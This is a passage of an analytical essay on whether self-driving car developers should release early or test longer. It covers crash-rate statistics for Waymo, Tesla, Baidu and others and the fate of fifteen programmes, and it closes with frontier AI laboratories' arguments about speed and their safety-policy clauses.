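These results are not forecasts, because they depend on the user's assumptions. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user chooses how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. It doesn't account for a bad crash slowing adoption. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between the two extremes.

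Suppose a backlash against early cars would keep every self-driving car off the road until 2070, while waiting until 2040 carries no such risk. Early release would save 1.1 million lives if there were no backlash, and waiting would save about 580,000, so early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above 47 percent. The backlashes so far have been much narrower. Uber and Cruise had to stop driving after their crashes, but Waymo carried on.

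Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, objected on different grounds, calling the analysis "deeply speculative" because nobody had agreed on how to measure the cars' safety or compare it with that of human drivers (Medical Xpress, 2017). By 2026 the association had moved closer to RAND's position. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, its chief executive complained that people expected self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record.

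RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and had worked on Google's project. It said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the report.

Martin's objection is harder to answer than the one about backlash. Under RAND's policy, a car is released when it is 10 percent safer than a human driver, so someone has to be able to tell when it has reached that level.

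### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A year before *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, had worked out how hard this is. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Suppose a developer's cars have driven n miles without killing anyone. To be 95 percent confident that they are no worse than human drivers, the developer needs n to be so large that cars with the human death rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

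(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 578 million.

A car with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45 percent chance of failing the test by being involved in at least one death in 275 million miles. The test also can't reliably identify the cars that RAND's policy would release, because a car 10 percent safer than a human driver would pass about 7 percent of the time, and a car that was no safer would pass 5 percent of the time.

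Smaller improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that its cars' death rate was 20 percent below the human rate. By the same formula, showing a 10 percent improvement would take about 51 billion miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected over fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a developer needs 3.9 million injury-free miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' injury rate is no higher, and 161 million miles to show a 20 percent improvement. But a car that avoids minor collisions may not avoid fatal ones as well.

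Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended adding simulation, tests of particular situations and small pilot programmes, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Some uncertainty would remain even then.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas and years, excluding freeways.

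Companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while people often don't report their own crashes to the police. So the IIHS researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Even counting the doubtful cases, only 22 percent of 736 crashes across all companies met this standard. Those that did included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, compared with about 203 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

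| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | −81% | −89% to −68% |
| Vehicles collided at an angle | 23 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| A vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| One vehicle only | 4 | −85% | −94% to −60% |
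| Pedestrian | 1 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
| Cyclist | 3 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

The confidence interval is the range of differences reasonably consistent with the data. When this range includes zero, as it does for cyclists, the study can't show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

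Waymo publishes its own, larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Its cars had about 183 crashes that injured anyone, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. They had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58, a reduction of 95 percent. Assuming the human figures are exact, the confidence intervals are roughly 79 to 85 percent for all injuries and 85 to 99 percent for the serious ones.

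The larger sample settles some questions that the IIHS study could not. Waymo's cars had 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 65, and 7 that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93. Among collisions between vehicles, injury crashes fell most at intersections, with 15 instead of 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 percent and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

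When a driverless car is in a rear-end crash, it is usually the one in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at the more serious rear-end crashes across all companies from 2021 to 2024. Driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles about an eighth as often as they were rear-ended, while human drivers did both equally often.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo employees designed the company's method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. The most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but they relied on its mileage figures and crash descriptions.

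Those descriptions can mislead a reader. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other, telling it to consider only where the vehicles touched. The companies' own data on the point of contact showed that the self-driving car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these. People reading the same descriptions might make similar mistakes.

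The estimated safety improvement also depends on the human benchmark. IIHS and Waymo found almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, 81 and 82 percent, but they used very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, IIHS used 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo used 6.71. IIHS included the wider urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. As a result, IIHS's figures imply a 76 percent reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo's imply 90 percent.

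Many of Waymo's cars, including 31 of the 64 in the IIHS study, were also empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Jang found that 28 percent of the driverless crashes in a comparable sample injured someone, against 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars lower the share of crashes that cause an injury without changing the number of crashes. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82 percent, and that measure depends much less on whether the Waymo had passengers.

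Empty driving also adds traffic. If 48 percent of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, as in California in the third quarter of 2026, its cars drive about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. By a rough calculation, Waymo would still have about two thirds fewer injury crashes per mile with a passenger than human drivers have per mile.

Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study period, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them since then for a statistical comparison. The average human driver is also an undemanding standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating that average does not by itself make a fleet safe.

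### What Waymo's mileage says about deaths

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance a fleet with no deaths would need to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. Waymo says this is not yet enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate count of them. It reports three crashes involving a serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal, unless there were other fatal crashes among the cases for which it had no police report.

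The national death rate isn't the best benchmark because it covers every kind of road and counts the people killed, while Waymo counts crashes that involve one of its cars. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

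A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have had one or none about 2 percent of the time, two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. So Waymo's record would pass the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance if one or none of its three crashes was fatal, but not if two or three were. The figures favour Waymo, and its record on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but they don't yet prove one.

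Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, because the human figures do, so one more crash could change the result even if Waymo did nothing wrong. In August 2026, for example, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

### Why Tesla's record is harder to read

Tesla's driver-assistance record shows how safely people drive with its software, not how safely the software drives alone. A trip without a crash may mean that the software drove well or that the owner took over in time. Owners can also choose to use the software where driving is easy. Supervising it can make drivers complacent, a risk Uber failed to plan for. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that many drivers trust these systems too much. In April 2024 NHTSA closed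 an investigation of Autopilot that had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse appeared to play a part. Without comparable mileage, that count can't show whether Autopilot was safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 miles without an onboard monitor by late July 2026. At the human rate in the IIHS study, that distance would have produced about 1.5 crashes serious enough to report to the police, and at Waymo's rate about 0.5. Tesla could therefore have had zero, one or two such crashes whether its cars were as safe as Waymo's or only as safe as human drivers. The mileage also provides almost no evidence about deaths, since Kalra and Paddock's test requires more than 700 times as many miles.

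The 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December would be enough to compare crash rates, because human drivers would have about 41 police-reported crashes over that distance and Waymo about 13. But the total probably includes miles with an employee on board, who may have prevented some crashes. A fair comparison needs, for each city, the miles driven without an employee on board and the crashes during those miles.

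Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Scanlon and colleagues say that only Waymo has published both in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. They have an interest in saying so, but IIHS also could not calculate a rate for any other company. For example, it counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but could not determine how many miles those cars had driven.

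Redactions are another obstacle. In NHTSA's public files, Tesla's descriptions of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025 were redacted as potentially confidential business information. Without a description, a researcher can't use the IIHS method to decide whether a crash was serious enough to count. Teoh and colleagues also found redactions in nearly all the descriptions companies filed between 2021 and 2024, although only two were too incomplete to classify.

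### What a shortcut adds to the case for speed

Waymo cites RAND's study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but also says its cars must meet set safety criteria before it releases them. These positions are consistent because RAND's argument applies to cars that are already safer than human drivers. The neurosurgeon's comparison with medicine works the same way, since researchers can stop a trial early because it has already shown that the treatment works.

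RAND also compared delays of decades, while a shortcut is more likely to save months. Suppose a company has a fleet as safe as Waymo's that would drive 100 million miles a year, and extra testing delays it by six months. Human drivers would cover those 50 million miles instead and, on Waymo's figures, have about 155 more injury crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to kill 0.6 people over that distance, so the delay would lead to less than one additional death.

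Far more people would die if the delay held back the whole industry. Once self-driving cars account for 80 percent of US miles and are 90 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 28,000 deaths a year, assuming 2024 mileage and death rates. Reaching that point six months later would mean about 14,000 more deaths. This case better describes a blanket ban, or a crash that turns regulators against every company. If one company delays while its rivals carry on, the result is much closer to the first case.

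Skipping the tests also makes it less certain that the cars are safe. If the fleet turned out to have twice the human rate of injury crashes, its first 50 million miles would cause roughly 190 additional injury crashes instead of preventing 155. The company would probably notice within a few million miles, but only because people had been hurt. It can limit that harm by starting with a few cars and safety drivers, then adding cars as the evidence improves. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered whether early deployment could save more lives overall by helping the cars become as safe as human drivers sooner, but warned that a crash by "a not-quite-there technology" could stop the industry.

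Waymo's record supports releasing a well-tested car before it is perfect, but not skipping the tests, since Waymo used safety drivers for years before it opened its driverless service to the public.

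## Comparing the programmes side by side

Uber's and Cruise's programmes ended badly while Waymo's and Tesla's are still growing, but four programmes are too few to show whether moving faster helped. The table adds eleven more. "Public rides" includes rides for invited members of the public. "None" means that no incident or penalty clearly changed the programme's course.

| Programme | Start | First public rides | First driverless service | Serious incident | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
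|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | April 2017 | October 2020 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes, 2026 | California freeway ban, November 2026 | Over 500,000 rides a week |
| Cruise | 2013 | February 2022 | February 2022 | Car dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 | Permit suspension, October 2023 | Closed, December 2024 |
| Baidu Apollo Go | 2013 | 2019 | August 2022 | About 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, March 2026 | Four-month halt in Wuhan | 30 cities (October) |
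| Motional (with nuTonomy) | 2013 | August 2016 | Planned for late 2026 | None | None | Running |
| Zoox | 2014 | September 2025 | September 2025 | Collision in Las Vegas, April 2025 | Recall, May 2025 | Running |
| Apple | 2014 | Never | Never | None | None | Closed, February 2024 |
| Uber | 2015 | September 2016 | Never | Car killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | Arizona suspension, March 2018 | Transferred to Aurora, December 2020 |
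| Tesla | 2015 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Fatal crashes with driver assistance | Recall of about 2 million cars, December 2023 | About 1,300 robotaxis |
| TuSimple | 2015 | Freight only | Test run, December 2021 | Truck hit a barrier, April 2022 | Federal investigation | Left US trucking, 2023 |
| Starsky | 2015 | Freight only | Test run, June 2019 | None | None | Closed, early 2020 |
| Argo AI | 2016 | December 2021 | Never | None | None | Closed, October 2022 |
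| Pony.ai | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 | Car hit a road sign in California, October 2021 | Permit suspension, November 2021 | 2,768 robotaxis (September) |
| WeRide | 2017 | November 2019 | 2025 | None | None | Over 1,800 vehicles (July) |
| Aurora | 2017 | Freight only | April 2025 | None | None | Running |
| Lyft | 2017 | Never | Never | None | None | Sold to Toyota, 2021 |

Waymo's ride count comes from *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The fleet and city figures for the Chinese companies, and the year of Pony.ai's first rides, come from *小马智行* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) dates Apple's exit, and IMD's *The state of the autonomous road race* dates Tesla's start from the launch of Autopilot. Most of the other dates are those the companies or regulators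 announced at the time.

### Whether the fastest programmes survived

Eight of the fifteen programmes are still running: Waymo, Baidu, Motional, Zoox, Tesla, Pony.ai, WeRide and Aurora. Here is how the fast and slow ones fared under four definitions of "fast":

| Definition of "fast" | Fast programmes still running | Other programmes still running |
|---|---|---|
| Started by 2014 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 9 |
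| Among the first five to give public rides | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Among the first three to offer driverless rides | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Ranked near the front in May 2018 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The second and third rows leave out freight companies and any company that never reached that stage. The last row uses Bloomberg's ranking, which has the advantage of being published before anyone knew the outcome. Bloomberg named Waymo and GM's Cruise as the clear leaders, with nuTonomy's owner and Zoox close behind. It placed Argo further back and called Uber, Tesla and Baidu "unusual cases and dark horses".

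The answer changes with the definition. The fast programmes did slightly better under three definitions and worse under the one closest to "first to deploy", but none of the differences means much. If start dates had no effect on survival, the early starters would still do at least this well 38 percent of the time by chance. Detecting a real difference as large as the one in the first row would take about 75 programmes in each group, which is more than the industry is ever likely to have.

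The third row also makes the latecomers look better than it should, because neither has offered the public driverless rides for as long as Cruise had when the DMV suspended its permits. Cruise had offered them for about 20 months, while Zoox has offered them for 15 and Tesla for less than 11.

The table also cannot show whether reaching driverless service early helps a programme survive. Six of the seven companies that have offered the public driverless rides are still running, compared with one of the five passenger programmes that have not. But a company has to survive for years before it can deploy, which explains the difference at least as well as any benefit from deploying.

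None of these definitions measures carelessness, because nobody has published comparable records of how much testing each company did before each step. Treating the companies that had bad crashes as the careless ones would assume the answer.

### Programmes that closed without a defining crash

Seven programmes closed or changed hands, but only Uber's and Cruise's did so after a crash that led a regulator to suspend them. Argo, Apple, Lyft and Starsky had no such crash, and TuSimple's crash was only one of its problems.

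Ford agreed to invest $1 billion in Argo in February 2017, when the start-up had only a few employees. One of its founders, Bryan Salesky, then spent a year hiring, according to Bloomberg, and Ford planned to have self-driving cars in 2021. Argo gave its first public rides in December 2021, with safety drivers, and was testing without them by May 2022. Its safety work may have prevented a crash, but it did not make the business worth funding, and Ford and Volkswagen stopped doing so in October 2022. Ford said profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off, and wrote off $2.7 billion. It moved its effort to driver assistance, as GM did two years later.

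Apple moved even more slowly. Meyer reports that its project lasted about ten years and never tested a car on public roads without a safety driver. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota for $550 million in 2021, four years after creating it. All of these programmes failed despite their caution, though they probably did less harm because of it.

Starsky, a small company that combined automated trucks with remote drivers, is the clearest case of a developer that put safety first and ran out of money. In June 2019 it drove a truck on a Florida highway with nobody inside. It failed to raise more money later that year and closed in early 2020. Its co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher then wrote that the company's heavy spending on safety had not impressed investors. Safety work is mostly invisible because it results in uneventful driving, whereas a truck that changes lanes by itself makes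 a good demonstration. Investors also could not easily check Starsky's estimate of how unlikely a fatal accident was.

Founders of failed companies have an obvious motive to blame investors, and Seltz-Axmacher gave other reasons for Starsky's failure, including bad timing, slow progress in machine learning and investors' dislike of a business that operated its own trucks. Even so, Starsky's experience suggests a reward for shortcuts that the arithmetic of V and L leaves out. A company can run out of money long before it has customers to win or lose. If investors pay for visible progress, an executive might skip invisible safety work to reach the next round of funding.

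The truck developer TuSimple was better at raising money, collecting more than $1 billion when it listed its shares in April 2021. That December, it completed an 80-mile trip in Arizona with nobody on board. In April 2022, one of its trucks veered into a concrete barrier with a safety driver in the cab after the software carried out a steering command that was minutes out of date, and federal regulators investigated. The board dismissed the chief executive that October over dealings with a Chinese truck company, and TuSimple left the US trucking business at the end of 2023. The crash suggests TuSimple was rushing, but the dispute over the Chinese company did at least as much damage.

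Aurora took about eight years to start a driverless freight service, between Dallas and Houston. Weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, although Aurora said its system did not need one. Zoox took 11 years and needed Amazon to buy it before then. Both are still running, but so is Pony.ai, which took about seven years.

### The Chinese operators

Baidu, China's largest search company, started developing self-driving software in 2013. In March 2018 the government let it test on 33 roads in the suburbs of Beijing, according to Bloomberg. In April 2022 Baidu and Pony.ai became the first robotaxi services in China allowed to leave the driver's seat empty, according to Roth's *Baidu and Pony.ai become first robotaxi services to operate without safety drivers*. Each car still had to carry a supervisor. By mid-2026 Baidu's cars had driven more than 350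 million kilometres, including 240 million (about 150 million miles) fully driverless, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Baidu's largest driverless zone, in Wuhan, covered 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, 80 to 100 Baidu cars stopped in the road there, some on ring roads and elevated highways. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought help, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

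According to 凤凰网, the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's central computers. But The Star reported in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July, so it is hard to say whether Baidu had skipped a test that would have found the fault. Baidu's managers have since shifted their priorities from accumulating test mileage and permits to making money on each ride.

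Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. By August people could again order its cars in some outlying districts, though in one district users waited a long time without getting one. The fault injured nobody but closed Baidu's most important driverless market for four months. Yet Baidu expanded from 28 cities in the second quarter to 30 by October. Cruise had no comparable second market, so a suspension in one state harmed it far more.

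Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in November that its robotaxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Without crash counts that outsiders can compare with Baidu's mileage, the claim is much weaker evidence than Waymo's record. Pony.ai's insurance costs are an indirect measure of safety. Insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Insurers lose money if they underestimate crashes, but a premium also reflects who is liable and how much business the insurer hopes to win.

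Neither Pony.ai nor WeRide has shown that growth leads to profit. Pony.ai's revenue rose 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $44.6 million, but its operating loss barely changed, at $68.7 million. In Guangzhou and Shenzhen, each car now earns more than it costs to run, but 虎嗅 points out that this excludes the cost of research and of entering new cities. It also considers Pony.ai's early lead insecure, because competitors can get the same permits, manufacturers and partners.

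### Why some programmes lasted

Money is the most popular explanation for Waymo's survival. Pedro Pacheco, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Meyer that having a sister company as profitable as Google gave Waymo "the comfort to take a somewhat cautious pace of growth". Other developers might move too fast because they had to justify themselves to investors. In this account, Waymo could be cautious because it had the money, so its success doesn't show that a poorer company could have taken the same approach.

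But Apple was just as rich and gave up, as did GM, Ford and Volkswagen. Eight of the fifteen programmes had a large owner or backer that could support them from its other business. Five of those eight are still running, compared with three of the other seven. The owner also had to remain patient, but patience is hard to separate from success, since an owner has more reason to keep paying for a programme that is going well.

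Waymo's technology may also have been better. Bloomberg reported that in 2017 Waymo's test cars had three collisions in more than 350,000 miles in California, while GM's had 22 in 132,000 miles, a rate about 19 times as high. Waymo's safety drivers also had to take over less often than those of any other company testing in the state. Most of GM's collisions were minor and not its cars' fault, and Ammann blamed the busy streets of San Francisco. Still, the gap was large enough to justify more questions from investors in 2018, when Bloomberg ranked the two companies together as clear leaders.

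Ammann's defence is also about the choice of city. Waymo opened its first service in the suburbs of Phoenix, where wide roads and dry weather make driving easier. Cruise chose dense streets because it expected its cars to learn more there. Its cars did meet more difficult situations, but in front of more people and a critical city government. Baidu's Wuhan outage shows that putting too much of a fleet in one city can be risky even when the city is welcoming.

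For companies without a rich owner, it mattered a great deal when they needed money. Starsky was trying to raise money in late 2019, just as enthusiasm was fading. Aurora raised money by going public in November 2021, shortly before investors lost interest in the industry. Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, told staff in 2022 that the main goal was to "stay alive", according to 虎嗅.

Robotaxis brought Pony.ai $9.0 million in 2022 and only $7.3 million in 2024, less than a tenth of its revenue that year. Over the same period, its revenue from trucks rose from $22.4 million to $40.4 million. Pony.ai could wait for the robotaxi market because it had something else to sell, as Tesla did with its cars. TuSimple failed even though it timed its fundraising well, raising its money at the top of the market.

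Regulators differed most in how they treated similar faults. After the Wuhan outage, Chinese regulators froze new permits for every company. Waymo's cars also stopped in large numbers during a power cut in San Francisco and again during Independence Day celebrations, paralysing traffic, according to 虎嗅's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026). Waymo nevertheless kept its permits. Local rules therefore affect the consequences of a failure, but they do not explain why Argo and Apple gave up before any regulator had punished them.

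Speed mattered less than either side of the original argument expected, and no single explanation fits all fifteen programmes. Access to money comes closest, since every survivor had it, but several programmes that closed had it too. Starsky, a careful company with little money, failed, and Ford lost patience despite its wealth.

### Who was paid anyway

The people who sold self-driving start-ups took much less risk than the companies that bought them:

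| Start-up | Buyer and year | Reported price | What became of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | Uber, 2016 | $680 million | Uber gave it up in 2020 |
| Cruise | GM, 2016 | More than $1 billion | GM closed it in 2024 |
| nuTonomy | Delphi, 2017 | $450 million | Became part of Motional |
| Zoox | Amazon, 2020 | About $1.2 billion | Running |

The first two prices overstate what the sellers received up front. GM valued the Cruise deal at $581 million in its accounts when the deal closed, about half of it in cash. Much of the rest depended on employees staying and meeting targets. Uber agreed to pay about 1 percent of its shares for Otto, and that payment also depended on meeting targets.

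Otto was less than a year old when Uber agreed to buy it. By May 2018 all four Otto co-founders had left Uber, which had also given Waymo shares worth $245 million to settle the trade secrets case, according to Bloomberg. The deal did not make Levandowski rich, because Uber dismissed the engineer before the new shares were due. Google had already paid Levandowski about $120 million for work on its own project, as Waymo disclosed in the lawsuit. In March 2020 a court confirmed that Levandowski owed Google $179 million over leaving the company, and Levandowski filed for bankruptcy.

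Levandowski's losses came from a dispute over leaving Google, not from the failure of Uber's cars. Cruise's founders and early investors had no such dispute with GM and sold the company more than seven years before the crash in San Francisco. The amount each received is not public, but the payment at closing alone was a large return on a company that was less than three years old and had never offered a driverless ride. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, stayed and was chief executive when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Some of the rewards therefore still depended on the programme, but GM bore most of the later losses.

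Cruise's early owners did well even though its programme failed. Zoox's investors did less well by waiting. In 2018 they valued the company at $3.2 billion, nearly three times what Amazon reportedly paid for it two years later. Those who invested at the peak lost money, even though Zoox's cars went on to carry the public.

For a founder who expects to sell within three years, V is the increase in the sale price from appearing to be ahead, and the buyer bears much of L. A shortcut that is a bad bet for the programme can therefore be a good one for the founder. There is no evidence that Cruise's founders reasoned this way. Buyers can reduce the temptation to take shortcuts by tying payment to later results, as Uber and GM partly did, though tying it to speed targets would increase that temptation.

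### Whether one company's crash harmed its rivals

Public opinion of self-driving cars worsened after Uber's crash in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks about a thousand US adults whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In December 2017, 63 percent said yes, down from 78 percent early that year. In April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, 73 percent said yes. The increase is too large to be sampling error, although a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in California in late March may have contributed to it. In early 2019 the figure was still 71 percent.

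Cruise's crash had no such effect. In AAA's later surveys, which let people say they were unsure, the share who were afraid rose from 55 percent in early 2022 to 68 percent in early 2023, months before the crash in San Francisco. It was 66 percent in early 2024, three months after the crash, and 61 percent a year later. By then many more people had seen or ridden in a Waymo, which may have mattered more than news about Cruise.

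The fear that followed Herzberg's death in 2018 did little harm to Uber's rivals. Toyota paused its road tests in the United States, and nuTonomy stopped for a few weeks at Boston's request. Arizona suspended only Uber, and Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix that December. The Japanese investor SoftBank still agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise on 31 May 2018, less than 11 weeks after the death, Bloomberg reported. In 2023 California likewise suspended only the company responsible, Cruise. The CPUC let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula the following March, while Cruise was still off the road.

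China's response in 2026 was much broader. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that regulators stopped issuing permits, which prevented every company from adding robotaxis, starting tests or entering new cities. Baidu's shares fell as much as 3.9 percent on the day of the news, and Pony.ai's and WeRide's fell about 2 percent. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Baidu's robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. Pony.ai and WeRide were therefore delayed twice because of their competitor Baidu, the first time without any accident.

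But existing services continued, and the freeze was short. Regulators finished reviewing the industry in late June and gradually began issuing permits again. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai's fleet even grew by about 250 cars in the two months to 24 May, to more than 1,700, and that WeRide added about 200 in April. Both companies were presumably using permits they already had. Pony.ai then added about 1,070 cars by the end of September, about twice its earlier monthly rate. The freeze may have slowed its expansion in the spring, but it may also have planned to add most of its cars later in the year.

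New safety rules may be a longer-lasting burden. A draft national standard completed in June would require every company's cars to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff, according to 凤凰网. Companies whose cars can already do this would have an advantage over Baidu, while the rest would have to pay to fix a weakness that Baidu exposed.

California's response to Cruise resembled the version of the two-firm example in which the rival gets the prize, and Waymo benefited most. China's response to the Wuhan outage resembled it only partly, because rivals could keep serving passengers but could not get permits to expand. No robotaxi accident has yet come close to destroying the market for every company.

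## What AI laboratories say about speed, and whether the driving record applies to them

Frontier AI laboratories, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, argue about speed in much the same terms as self-driving companies did. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Three beliefs appear in their writing. The first is that whoever builds powerful AI first will gain a decisive lead. The second is that a careful laboratory must stay near the front to have any influence. The third, the only one that directly permits a safety shortcut, is that a laboratory may relax its safeguards if its rivals don't keep theirs.

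### A lead that nobody can close

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic expected those models to start automating large parts of the economy. This is similar to Ammann's argument, and both Anthropic and GM were addressing investors they wanted money from. At the end of 2026 several companies are still competing for the lead, and none has pulled away on the schedule Anthropic's forecast implied, though the forecast could still come true.

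Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since applied a similar idea to countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued against helping authoritarian states develop AI. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he put China several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and expected the "critical period" for building powerful AI to fall within those years. If he is right, the case for shortcuts is weaker, because a two-month test would use up only a small part of a lead of several years.

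In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the belief that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world. They point out that at most one country can win such a race, and that the winner might not be the United States. They also cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

OpenAI has recently played down the value of being ahead. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a technical lead "will matter little" if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. Lehane was writing weeks after a serious security incident at OpenAI, so the company had reason to stress trust.

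### Influence from near the front

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing and start helping if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first.

Anthropic argues for a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company wanted to show that careful development can succeed commercially and to get laboratories to compete on safety. Amodei argued that not building AI at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

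A laboratory that believes this only has to be close enough to the front for customers, officials and rivals to pay attention. Waymo's record gives the idea mixed support. Waymo stayed near the front and published its mileage, but its competitors did not follow its example.

Laboratories can also use the belief to justify almost any increase in speed, since each can regard itself as the careful one. By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought investing in safety was enough, and wrote that laboratories had to improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

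### Clauses about rivals' safeguards

Many AI companies have published policies on when they would hold back a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Some policies also account for the possibility that rivals will take fewer precautions.

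OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. But the April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

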